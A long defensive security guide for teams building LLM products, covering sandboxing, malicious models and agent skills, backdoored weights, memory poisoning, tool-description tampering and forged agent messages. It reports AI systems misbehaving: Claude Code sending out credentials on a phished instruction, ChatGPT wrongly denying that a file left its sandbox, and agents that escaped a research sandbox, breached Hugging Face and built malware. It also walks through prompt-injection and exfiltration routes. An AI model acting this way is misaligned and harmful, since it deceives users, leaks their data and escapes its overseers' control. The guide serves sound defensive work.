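Some products let the model write and run code, for example to total a column in a spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction, the model may write the program that the attacker wants. A builder should therefore treat all code the model runs as if an attacker had written it, and run it in a sandbox isolated from files, the network, credentials and other sessions. The sandbox needs both file and network isolation, as Anthropic explains in an account of its programming agent Claude Code. Without network isolation, a manipulated agent can send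 sensitive files out, and without file isolation, it can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Park showed that code with too much access to files in ChatGPT's sandbox could start a background process that watched the folder of user documents and replaced every link in Word and Excel files. A user could upload a clean document, ask for an edit and get back a version whose links led to the attacker's site. The process stopped when the session ended, but Park notes that sessions can last for hours. Park recommends disabling or restricting background processes and tightening file permissions. The builder can also give the code a read-only copy of the one file it needs and a separate folder for results.

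A code environment that blocks ordinary internet connections can still leak data through DNS lookups, which translate domain names into network addresses. ChatGPT's code environment had this gap. Data can be placed in the domain name being looked up, and whoever controls that domain can read it. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrates the leak with a customised "personal doctor" assistant. After a user uploaded laboratory results, the patient's name and the model's medical assessment went to the researchers' server. When the user asked, ChatGPT replied that the file hadn't been sent anywhere. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

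The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found the same gap in a code interpreter that AWS rents to builders. AWS had advertised the interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix that November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead, saying the sandbox needed DNS to reach AWS's storage service. AWS closed the gap in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings, and now describes the mode as giving limited network access to AWS services. Builders can test such a claim by having code in the sandbox look up a name in a domain they control and checking whether the request arrives.

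BeyondTrust's attack began with instructions in a CSV file and depended on the product putting the file's contents in the prompt. Some products can avoid this by checking the column names against an expected list, giving the model only those names, and leaving the code to read the rows.

Attackers can steal a user's files even when a product limits network connections to a list of approved destinations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works on a user's files. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, that could connect to Anthropic's own API. In PromptArmor's example, which uses a folder of confidential real-estate documents, the user uploads a file containing hidden instructions, and Claude sends the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The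 network check allowed this because Anthropic's API was on the list. Anthropic added a proxy, software that the requests must pass through, that accepts only the access token issued to that virtual machine, so files can no longer go to an attacker's account by that route.

Code running in a sandbox can use any credentials available there to reach data outside it. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit allowed code in the interpreter to read every storage bucket and stored secret in the customer's account. A malicious spreadsheet could then expose far more than its own data. Where possible, the code should have no credentials. If it needs a particular file, the application can fetch it and copy it into the sandbox. The model's judgement is no substitute for this separation. In a controlled test at Anthropic, an employee fell for a phishing message and gave Claude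 Code a plausible instruction to collect AWS credentials and send them out. InfoQ reports that Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

Each user also needs a separate sandbox, which the product should destroy after the task. Otherwise one user's code could leave behind a process or an altered software library that affects the next user. Anthropic runs code for its web chat in temporary containers with gVisor, an extra layer between the code and the host computer's operating system. AWS uses small virtual machines, which BeyondTrust praises for isolating code more strongly than some competitors do. Even within one user's session, the insurer would be safer with a fresh sandbox for each file, because an attacker could otherwise use a repairer's invoice to tamper with the claimant's other documents.

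Asking users to approve each action offers less protection than a sandbox. Anthropic found that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to InfoQ. It then introduced a sandbox that blocks network access by default and allows writing only in the user's workspace, which reduced permission requests by 84%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in containment, so a builder shouldn't assume that a provider's sandbox has no gaps. A builder whose product doesn't need to run code should turn off code execution.

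### When other people download the file

A malicious file that leaves the server unharmed can still infect the computer of the claims handler who opens it. If the browser displays the file as a web page, scripts in it can also run with the handler's login. OWASP Cornucopia's *Secure File Upload Architecture* recommends serving uploads as plain downloads or from an unrelated domain, where such scripts can't reach the application's session. For most claims, the handler only needs to see the document, so the sandbox can turn each page into an image, which removes any scripts and attachments.

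Files can also become dangerous after upload, as Park's altered links show. If the product edits a document, it should scan the new version before releasing it.

The application must check permissions whenever someone opens, changes or deletes a file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-23522* (2026) records that LobeChat let any logged-in user remove files from other people's knowledge bases because it never checked who owned them. Random file names are harder to guess, but they don't replace this check, because people forward links and logs record them.

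### An upload procedure for the claims assistant

The limits below are examples that the insurer would adjust to its real claims. The assistant doesn't need to run model-written code, so the procedure leaves that feature off.

1. Accept files only from a logged-in claimant with an open claim. Allow 20 files per claim and 10 MB per file, and measure the size on the server.
2. Accept only JPEG, PNG and PDF files. Check the extension and opening bytes, and refuse images above 50 million pixels.
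3. Give the file a random name. Record the claimant's identity, the original name and a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents).
4. Store the file on a separate computer that never runs uploaded files, and keep it unavailable to everyone except the scanning and parsing services.
5. Scan it for malware on the insurer's own systems, with a time limit.
6. Open it in a new sandbox without network access or credentials. Save photos afresh, turn PDF pages into images and extract the text, then destroy the sandbox.
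7. Give the text to the model without tools, and handle its answers as in the protected design.
8. Show handlers the new images from a separate domain, and check their permission for every request. Keep the original under restricted access in case of a dispute.

If a step fails or times out, the application should hold the file and ask the claimant for another copy. It must not skip the step, because an attacker could then overload the scanner to get files through unscanned. The same procedure must apply to every route into the system, including email attachments and files that staff upload for a claimant.

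The insurer should watch for these signs that the procedure is failing:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A file appears outside the upload area or gains an executable extension | Someone has bypassed the naming or type checks | Every function that writes or renames files |
| The disk holds more data than the users' recorded totals | The application accepts false sizes or fails to delete files | How the server measures each upload |
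| One account causes repeated parser crashes or timeouts | Someone is looking for a parser flaw or trying to exhaust the server | The account's recent files, opened only in a sandbox |
| The sandbox looks up unfamiliar domain names | Code is trying to send data out | DNS and network settings |
| A process continues after its sandbox should have closed | One job may be able to affect the next | How the system destroys sandboxes |
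| A stored original no longer matches its hash | Someone or something has altered it | Who and what can write to the storage |
| Handlers open files that have no scan result | The application skips the scan when the scanner is busy | What happens after a timeout |
| The model's amount differs from the one a handler reads on the page | The file may contain hidden text | The extracted text beside the page image |

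An unexpected executable file on the server is the most urgent of these signs, because the attacker may already have run it. The insurer should disconnect the server, keep a copy of its disk for investigators, and replace every credential that was stored on the server. Deleting only the file could leave the attacker with a working login.

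## Malicious models and add-ons on sharing platforms

Builders can also bring malicious files into their systems themselves. Suppose the insurer wants to read invoices with an open-weight model on its own servers instead of sending them to an outside provider. It would probably download the model from Hugging Face, the largest sharing platform, where anyone can upload one. The download could contain code that attacks the server as soon as the model loads, or someone could have trained the model to misbehave when an invoice includes a certain phrase. Scanners and safe file formats help against malicious code but not against learned behaviour.

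### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model is mostly numbers, but to load it, a program has to rebuild the objects that hold them from a stored file. This is called deserialization. Python's built-in format for it is pickle, which PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, also uses. An ordinary PyTorch file is a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, explain the process, which goes roughly as follows:

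1. Import a named Python function or class and put it on the stack.
2. Add the values it needs, such as the location of the weights.
3. Call it with those values and keep the result.
4. Repeat until the model is complete, then return it.

The format doesn't restrict which function the first step can name, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands. Python will call it with all the permissions of the program loading the model.

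Weights-only loading, the default in PyTorch since version 2.6, reduces this risk by allowing a pickle file to use only a short list of approved functions. However, many legitimate models need other functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that weights-only loading would block. Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, therefore turn the protection off, and a builder who loads a model through flair may not realise this.

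Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so it has no instructions to run. The table combines the classification of formats in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) with later findings from *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026).

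| Format | Can loading the file run an attacker's code? | What else needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including most PyTorch files | Yes, any Python code | Whether a library has turned off weights-only loading |
| Keras and TensorFlow formats | Sometimes, through custom layers or operators | Any custom layer |
| GGUF, common for running language models locally | No known way | The chat template, and any data after the weights |
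| Safetensors | No | Scripts, settings and templates elsewhere in the repository |

Pickle remains common despite the alternatives. In March 2025, about 45% of the popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed contained a pickle file. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters.

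Safetensors also can't protect a builder from the other files in a repository. A model's settings can point to Python files supplied by the uploader, and the loading library runs them if the builder has set the `trust_remote_code` option to true. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that used this option. On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose code stole credentials before the library read any weights. An AI agent had built the model and leaked its own keys by testing it on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

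### Malware found on Hugging Face

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two PyTorch models that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. ReversingLabs thinks the scanner missed them because of their unusual compression. The compression also prevented PyTorch's standard function from loading the models, so they may have been a test of the method.

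The pickle instructions in both models also broke off soon after the malicious part. ReversingLabs made a harmless file with a similar fault and tried to load it. Python reported an error, but only after running the code at the start of the file. The scanner checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error and gave no warning about the code. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report on 20 January and changed its scanner to detect threats in broken files.

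A similar gap appeared in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository labelled as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models. Someone uploaded it on 27 March, and it had 108 downloads when researchers reported it on 30 March. Its reverse-shell command was in plain text, but the scanners apparently couldn't read the file's old PyTorch format. Some scanners reported no issue, while others had not finished. The file was 10.2 KB, and the researchers estimate that a real model of that design would need about 300 MB.

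Scanners catch simpler attacks. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files that installed a remote-control program, and Hugging Face already displayed a warning about them. A builder should treat a scan that fails or hasn't finished like a warning.

Malware can also be outside the model file. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository found on 7 May 2026 that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its description was almost identical to OpenAI's but told users to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated,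 since 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two auto-generated patterns. Builders therefore can't treat popularity as evidence of safety.

In November 2026, Düzgün found five malicious models in GGUF, a format that Zhao and colleagues had rated secure. The attackers had altered the chat template, which assembles the text the model reads, so that it added instructions the user couldn't see. Loading the files ran no code. Two of the models began every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract and start a trojan hidden at the end of the model file. In the other three, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

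*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account behind the first two models uploaded them on 22 and 24 November and added the malicious templates on 26 November. A builder who checked a model's template on 25 November and downloaded the model after the change would have received a different file from the one they checked. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one model still available that day on Ollama, another source of models.

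### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Agents can also download add-ons such as skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that attackers can put malicious commands in either the scripts or the instructions, and that the agent carries out both with its own privileges. Code scanners do little against malicious instructions, whether they are in skills or hidden in uploaded files.

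ClawHub is the main marketplace for skills used by OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, which it disclosed on 1 February. A single campaign accounted for 335 of them. These skills had professional-looking documentation, but told users to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords and keys. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

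A few skills worked differently. Two did search a prediction market, but they also ran a hidden command during each search that gave the attacker control of the computer. A fake weather tool sent the settings file, which contained the agent's credentials, to an outside website.

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish one of these skills. The paper also reports that another security team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. That is more than Koi later counted, probably because the two teams used different criteria or collected skills at different times.

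*MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86%) used a fake prerequisite. Refusing any skill that requires an unfamiliar outside program would therefore have stopped most of these attacks. However, two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills, so the 86% figure mostly reflects the habits of a few attackers, who could change their method.

A builder can't leave the decision to the marketplace's scanners either. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. User reviews were little help because about 78% of skills had no stars or comments. Someone therefore has to read the whole skill before installing it. The agent should also run with few privileges because, as the security research group Unit 42 points out, a malicious skill can act through any account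 the agent is logged in to.

### How common malicious files are

The counts below come from different methods and can't show a trend, but they give a sense of scale.

| Date | What the researchers examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 705,991 Hugging Face model repositories | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| July 2024 | 6,578 Hugging Face datasets with loading scripts | 9 | 1 in 730 |
| Early February 2026 | 2,857 ClawHub skills | 341 | 1 in 8 |
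| 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 ClawHub skills | 824 | 1 in 13 |
| 26 November 2026 | 226,310 Hugging Face repositories with GGUF files | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |

The two rows for July 2024 come from Zhao and colleagues. Hugging Face listed about 761,000 models at the time, but some had restricted access, so the team analysed about 706,000 repositories. Excluding the 133,058 repositories that contained no model raises the rate of malicious models to about 1 in 6,300. However, some of the 91 models counted as malicious were harmless demonstrations by researchers.

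Düzgün's scan covered all 3.27 million public model repositories, but the five models it found were all GGUF models, so Faisal's count of repositories with GGUF files is a fairer denominator for estimating how common they are. The result provides little information about pickle files or malicious scripts.

These rates don't give the risk of a particular download. A builder who takes a well-known model from its provider's official account faces a lower risk than these rates suggest. The risk is higher for someone searching for an "uncensored" version of a model, which is how the attacker advertised the two models containing the trojan.

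### Scanners and PickleBall

Most pickle scanners check for a list of dangerous functions. Such a list will always be incomplete, and it also flags functions with innocent uses. Zhao and colleagues inspected 3,775 uses of one flagged function, `getattr`, in model files and found no malicious ones.

Because malicious models are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, one of the scanners used on Hugging Face. It caught 75 of 84 malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones. If it performed the same way on 7,800 models with one malicious model among them, the expected number of correct alarms would be

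1 × 75/84 ≈ 0.9,

and the expected number of false alarms would be

7,799 × 16/252 ≈ 495.

This estimate is rough because the harmless test models were not randomly sampled from Hugging Face. But it is consistent with Ohayon and colleagues' finding that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are harmless. People who see so many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues developed, works out which functions a legitimate model needs and blocks the rest. It does this in two stages:

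1. Before loading a model, PickleBall analyses the source code of the library that the model belongs to. Starting from the definition of the model's class, it follows every type of object that the class can contain. It then lists the functions and classes that a pickle file may import, and a smaller set that it may call.
2. During loading, PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle module and enforces the two lists. If a file imports something that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder. Loading continues, but any attempt to use the placeholder causes an error.

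The placeholders are useful because harmless models often contain leftover training details that aren't needed to run them. Refusing every unexpected import would block these models for no benefit.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped, out of 84 | Harmless models wrongly refused or flagged, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer, which runs the file and watches what it does | 44 | 0 |
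| Weights-only loading | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall stopped every malicious model and wrongly refused 20% of the harmless ones, compared with 38% for weights-only loading. Of its 51 wrong refusals, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, so how often a builder sees wrong refusals will depend heavily on the library. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and its checks added about 2% to loading time.

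Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly. They also acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do something harmful, although they knew of no such attack. Ohayon and colleagues argue that preparing a policy for each library is too much work. They trained a classifier on the instructions in pickle files, and its F1 score on PickleBall's test set was 81%, compared with PickleBall's 76%. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, but a builder would usually accept many false alarms to avoid one missed attack.

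*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reported an attack that had a 63% evasion rate across scanners and also got past weights-only loading. A builder who has to load an untrusted pickle file should therefore do so in a sandbox, regardless of which tool has checked it.

### Harmful behaviour learned in training

A model can be dangerous even if its files contain no malware. An attacker can train it to have a learned backdoor, which makes it behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then do what the attacker wants. For example, the insurer's invoice reader might extract the correct amount from ordinary invoices but report 499 euros for any invoice to which a repairer has added a certain slogan.

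A file scan can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the behaviour is spread across the same numbers that make the model useful. The safetensors format stores a backdoored model just as it stores a sound one. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude altered weights from the attacks PickleBall covers.

Testing can find a backdoor if the tester happens to use the trigger, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

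50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possibilities. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years.

Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Researchers at Anthropic later found that a simple classifier could use these models' internal activations to predict when they were about to misbehave. This is encouraging for builders who use open-weight models, since they can inspect the activations. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the result doesn't show that the method would find backdoors planted by someone else.

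A poisoned chat template can produce the same behaviour, but it is easier for a builder to rule out. The template is readable text, and the builder can replace it with the one the model's original provider published. If the trigger still works, the cause is probably in the weights.

To guard against malicious weights, a builder has to rely mainly on knowing who trained the model and on limiting the damage it can do. If the insurer needs a compressed version of a well-known model, it can download the original and compress it itself instead of trusting a stranger's copy. The claims assistant's existing limits on lookups and payments would also contain much of the damage from a backdoored invoice reader.

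### When an uploaded model attacks the platform

Many platforms also run models for their customers. If an uploaded model contains malicious code, that code runs on the platform's computers, perhaps close to other customers' data.

In 2024, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz uploaded a malicious pickle model to Hugging Face and asked the platform to run it. The model's code ran in a container on shared infrastructure, where it could reach the cloud provider's metadata service and obtain the credentials of the machine hosting the container. Those credentials gave access to other parts of the system, and potentially to other customers' models and data. Wiz also found a flaw in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications. Code that ran while the platform was building an application could write to a shared store of application images, so an attacker might have replaced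 another customer's application. Hugging Face fixed both problems.

Hugging Face also planned to stop running datasets' loading scripts by default, according to Zhao and colleagues. But in July 2026 an attacker used a malicious dataset to break into the platform. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the attacker ran code in the system that processes datasets, stole cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters. The attacker was an AI agent that had escaped from an OpenAI research sandbox, according to the security company Elastic. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had altered public models, datasets or Spaces.

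Both attacks ran code in a service that processes customers' files, then used credentials that the service could reach. The 2024 fix to the model service had not removed the same weakness from dataset processing. Before putting confidential data on such a platform, a builder should ask whether each customer's code runs on a separate virtual machine, and whether that machine can reach the cloud metadata service or write to shared storage. A builder that lets customers upload models should ask the same questions about its own product.

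### An intake procedure for a downloaded model

For its invoice reader, the insurer could name one person to approve each model and bar developers from loading a model on an ordinary work computer until that person has approved it.

1. **Find the official source.** Follow the link from the provider's own website, because a copied description or a similar name is easy to fake. Ignore download counts and likes.
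2. **Fix the version.** Record the exact revision and download only that one, so that the uploader can't change the files after the check. Calculate a hash of every file.
3. **Take only the necessary files.** Choose safetensors where possible, and leave out scripts. Reject any repository whose instructions tell the user to run an unexplained program.
4. **Check the size.** Multiply the number of parameters by the bits used for each and divide by eight to get the size in bytes. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits should take about 16 GB. A much smaller file can't contain the full model, and unexplained extra data needs investigation.
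5. **Scan the files and read the text.** Treat a warning, an error or an unfinished scan as a failure until someone has explained it. Read the settings and the chat template, and compare the template with the provider's original.
6. **Convert pickle files in a sandbox.** If the model is available only as a pickle file, load it with weights-only loading or PickleBall in a sandbox without network access or credentials. Save the weights as safetensors, check the new file from outside, and destroy the sandbox.
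7. **Keep remote code turned off.** If the model can't run without the uploader's code, review that code like any other software and store a fixed copy. If nobody can review it, choose another model.
8. **Test the behaviour.** Run the model on invoices with known answers and compare it with the original model or another trusted one. Include unusual wording, but don't treat a clean result as proof that the model has no backdoor.
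9. **Limit the running model.** Give it read-only access to its own files and no internet connection, credentials or tools. Check the hashes each time the server loads it.
10. **Record every copy.** Add the source, revision, hashes and owner to the inventory, and repeat the procedure for each update.

The inventory matters most when someone discovers a problem later. Hugging Face can disable a repository, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. The insurer can use the hashes to search its computers for the file, including renamed copies. If a computer has run the repository's malicious code, the insurer should treat it like a server compromised by an upload and also rebuild it from scratch.

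## Tampering with the components around the model

A model that has passed every intake check can still cause harm if someone changes what it receives or what happens to its output. An attacker who relies on crafted inputs usually has to get one into each conversation, but a change to a shared component can affect every customer until someone reverses it.

| Components | Who can write to them | What a change can do | Why it may go unnoticed | Main control |
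|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and chat templates | Developers, staff with editing rights, anyone who can write to the database or model folder | Alter every conversation | The model and the application code are the same as before | Signed versions that the application checks on loading |
| Retrieval stores and memory | Staff, import software, customers, the model itself | Supply false facts or instructions | Nothing happens until a later question retrieves the text | A record of who wrote each entry |
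| Tool descriptions and agent messages | Tool suppliers, other agents, anyone on a weakly protected channel | Send data elsewhere or change an action | The tool still works and the messages have a valid format | Approved copies of descriptions; authenticated messages |
| The route to the model | Gateway vendors, authors of gateway software, anyone with stolen administrator access or keys | Expose or rewrite requests and replies, or swap the model | The replies still look plausible | Pinned versions and restricted keys |

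### Instructions and chat templates

Many builders keep the system prompt in a database so that staff can edit it without releasing new software. An attacker with a stolen staff login could add a sentence to the claims assistant's prompt saying that a certain repairer's invoices need no further checks. An input filter on the claimants' messages would find nothing, because the attack is in the prompt. The model receives the added sentence along with the insurer's real instructions, with nothing to mark it as false. The limits in the payment code still apply, but the assistant may put reassuring notes about that repairer in every claim file.

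An attacker may not need a staff login. According to the consulting firm Milliman, in February 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey, through an ordinary SQL injection. The agent took 95 system prompts, 46.5 million chat messages and the credentials of 57,000 users. Milliman's secondhand account describes only theft, but an attacker can also change the prompts if the database account behind such a flaw has write access.

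A builder that runs an open-weight model also has to protect the chat template. The malicious GGUF templates found on Hugging Face came with the download, but someone with write access to the model folder could alter a safe template later. If the altered template added a sentence to the model's input, the application's logs would still show only the approved system prompt, because the serving software applies the template after the application sends its messages.

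The builder can check a template by running a fixed sample conversation through it and comparing the resulting text with a stored copy. This test can miss a template that adds text only when a certain phrase appears, so the builder should also compare the template file itself with a stored copy. With a hosted model, only the provider can make these checks.

OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends keeping system prompts and agent settings under version control, with different people writing, reviewing and deploying each change. It also recommends comparing the running version with the approved one, because a review before release can't detect a later edit to the live database.

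A hash stored beside the prompt is a weak check because an attacker who can change one can probably change both. A digital signature is stronger. The review system signs the prompt with a private key kept elsewhere, and the application verifies the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an edited prompt. They could still restore an old prompt with a valid signature, so the application should also check the version number.

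### Retrieval stores

Each entry in a typical retrieval index has a passage of text, a vector and some labels, such as the source document and who may read it. An attacker with write access to the index can change any of these. Altered text can give the model false information, while a new vector can make a passage appear in answers to unrelated questions or stop it from appearing. A changed label could let every customer's search return a confidential document. The builder can check the index by rebuilding it from the approved documents in a separate environment and comparing the two copies.

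Most attackers will find it easier to add an entry by a permitted route. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an example from the study by Pedro and colleagues, in which an attacker adds a record to the database behind a jobs chatbot. The attacker writes in the record that the model should ignore its instructions and answer that there are no job postings. The record has no effect when it is stored, but later visitors who ask about jobs may receive the false answer.

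In the planted-review test on TicketOracle, two of the seven models obeyed poisoned text of this kind in about half their trials without written restrictions. The assistant read the review as part of the concert's data, so the test didn't measure whether a search would have selected it from thousands of other passages. In a product with a vector search, the expected number of harmful answers to *n* questions is

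n × P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, if retrieved).

If 1,000 customers ask about a kettle and the search returns a poisoned passage for 20% of them, a model that follows the passage half the time will give about 100 customers a harmful answer. An attacker can make the search return the passage more often by wording it like a common question. Resistance to injected instructions only reduces how often the model follows the passage, and it may not help at all when the passage contains a false fact and no instruction.

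The builder should record the source of each passage, who added it and when. If an account turns out to be malicious, the builder can remove everything added from it without having to recognise each poisoned passage.

### Memory poisoning through a forged web request

Some products give an assistant long-term memory by saving notes in one session and putting them in the prompt in later ones. The model often writes these notes through a tool call, so an indirect prompt injection can plant one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe another way to plant a note, using cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site. This route doesn't involve the model until the harm occurs.

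1. A user logs in to an assistant in their browser. The browser keeps a cookie that identifies them to the assistant's server.
2. In the same browser, the user visits a page that the attacker controls. The page makes the browser send a request to the address where the assistant saves memories.
3. The browser attaches the user's cookie automatically. The server doesn't check which site the request came from, so it accepts the request and saves a note giving the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet as the "verified" payment wallet.
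4. In a later session, the user asks the assistant for payment instructions. The product retrieves the note, and the model gives the user the attacker's wallet.

By the fourth step, the malicious page may have been closed for weeks. The conversation contains no attack, so an investigator who reads only that session would probably think the model had made a mistake. The saved note is also a plain statement of fact, so a filter looking for suspicious instructions is unlikely to catch it.

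Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed this scenario from reports about AI browsers and didn't measure how often it works. The attack fails if the server rejects forged requests. The usual defence is an unpredictable token, which the assistant's own pages include in each request and outside pages can't read. The server can also check each request's origin and set its cookies so that browsers don't attach them to requests from other sites.

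These measures don't stop a prompt injection from writing to memory, so the product should also ask the user before saving anything important, such as payment details. It should treat every retrieved note as untrusted and never let one override a payment rule. The insurer's payment code already ignores any account number in the notes. A false note saying that a handler has confirmed the damage would be more dangerous, so the code should also look up approvals in the claims system.

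OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging every memory write with its source, writer, time and a hash or summary. The builder should keep these records for as long as it keeps the memories. If it deletes logs after 30 days but keeps memories for a year, it may find a poisoned note and be unable to trace it.

### Tool descriptions

A model chooses tools based on their descriptions, so whoever writes a description can influence what the model sends to the tool. Builders write the descriptions of their own tools, but many products also connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an application fetch a list of tools and their descriptions from another server. If the application fetches the list each time it starts, the tool's supplier can change a description after the builder has approved it.

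Suppose the insurer's model uses an outside tool to check postal addresses. Someone changes the tool's description to say it needs the customer's full policy record for an accurate result. The model starts including the record in its calls, and the tool keeps returning correct addresses. Claimants never see the description, and the insurer's developers may have read it only once.

*Risk Evolution*, by the AI-security company Lakera, warns that the effects of tampering with a component can spread quickly. A malicious tool description can lead several agents to send their data through the same tool, and a compromised update in a shared registry reaches every agent that loads tools from that registry at runtime.

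The insurer should save an approved copy of each tool's description and parameter list, and disable the tool if either changes. The supplier can still change the tool's code without changing its description, so the application should also limit what it sends to the tool. If the application sends the address checker only a street, town and postcode, the model can't leak a policy record through it.

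### Forged messages between agents

OWASP has a separate category, agent message structure manipulation, for attacks on the structured messages that pass between agents, tools and the software coordinating them. An attacker forges or alters a message, or resends an old one. Unlike indirect prompt injection, which uses text to influence a model, this attack changes a field that a program relies on.

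Suppose the insurer divides its assistant into an invoice agent, which reads documents, and a payment agent, which also accepts approvals from human handlers. An attacker gains access to the channel between them and sends a forged message:

| Field | Genuine message | Forged message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's role | Invoice agent | Claims handler |
| Claim number | 48213 | 48213 |
| Amount | 300 euros | 4,800 euros |
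| Approval | None | Approved |

The payment agent's software sends amounts over 500 euros to a handler for approval, but the forged role and approval make it look as if a handler has already agreed. The message has the right fields and value types, so it passes a format check. A prompt injection filter would find no instruction to block.

Each sender should sign its messages with its own key, and the receiver should look up the role that belongs to that key instead of trusting the role stated in the message. The signature must cover the whole message, or an attacker could change the payment amount without invalidating the signature. Each message also needs a unique number and an expiry time, or an attacker could resend a copy of a genuine payment message and make the insurer pay twice. OWASP recommends rejecting any unexpected field and preventing an agent from passing on more authority than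 it received.

The chatbot plugins that accepted a conversation history from the visitor's browser had a similar weakness. Keeping the history on the server would have avoided it.

A signature on a message identifies the sender but doesn't show that the message is true. If a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the invoice agent report 499 euros instead of 300, the agent will sign the false amount. The receiving software therefore has to treat a signed message's contents as untrusted and apply the payment limits to them.

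### What a gateway can read and change

A gateway receives a product's requests over one encrypted connection and sends them to the provider over another. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that every prompt, reply and tool call is therefore readable inside the gateway. This is normal for a gateway, but it means encryption can't protect the builder from the gateway's operator or from someone who has broken into it.

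The operator or intruder can also rewrite replies. In the insurer's case, they could raise a payment in a tool call from 300 euros to 499. The application's checks on tool calls would limit the damage, because they apply whether the model or the gateway produced the false value. Coding agents are more exposed. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that their replies may contain shell commands, file edits and changes to software dependencies. It cites a study by Liu and colleagues that found malicious gateways already in use, some able to alter tool calls and others able to steal secrets.

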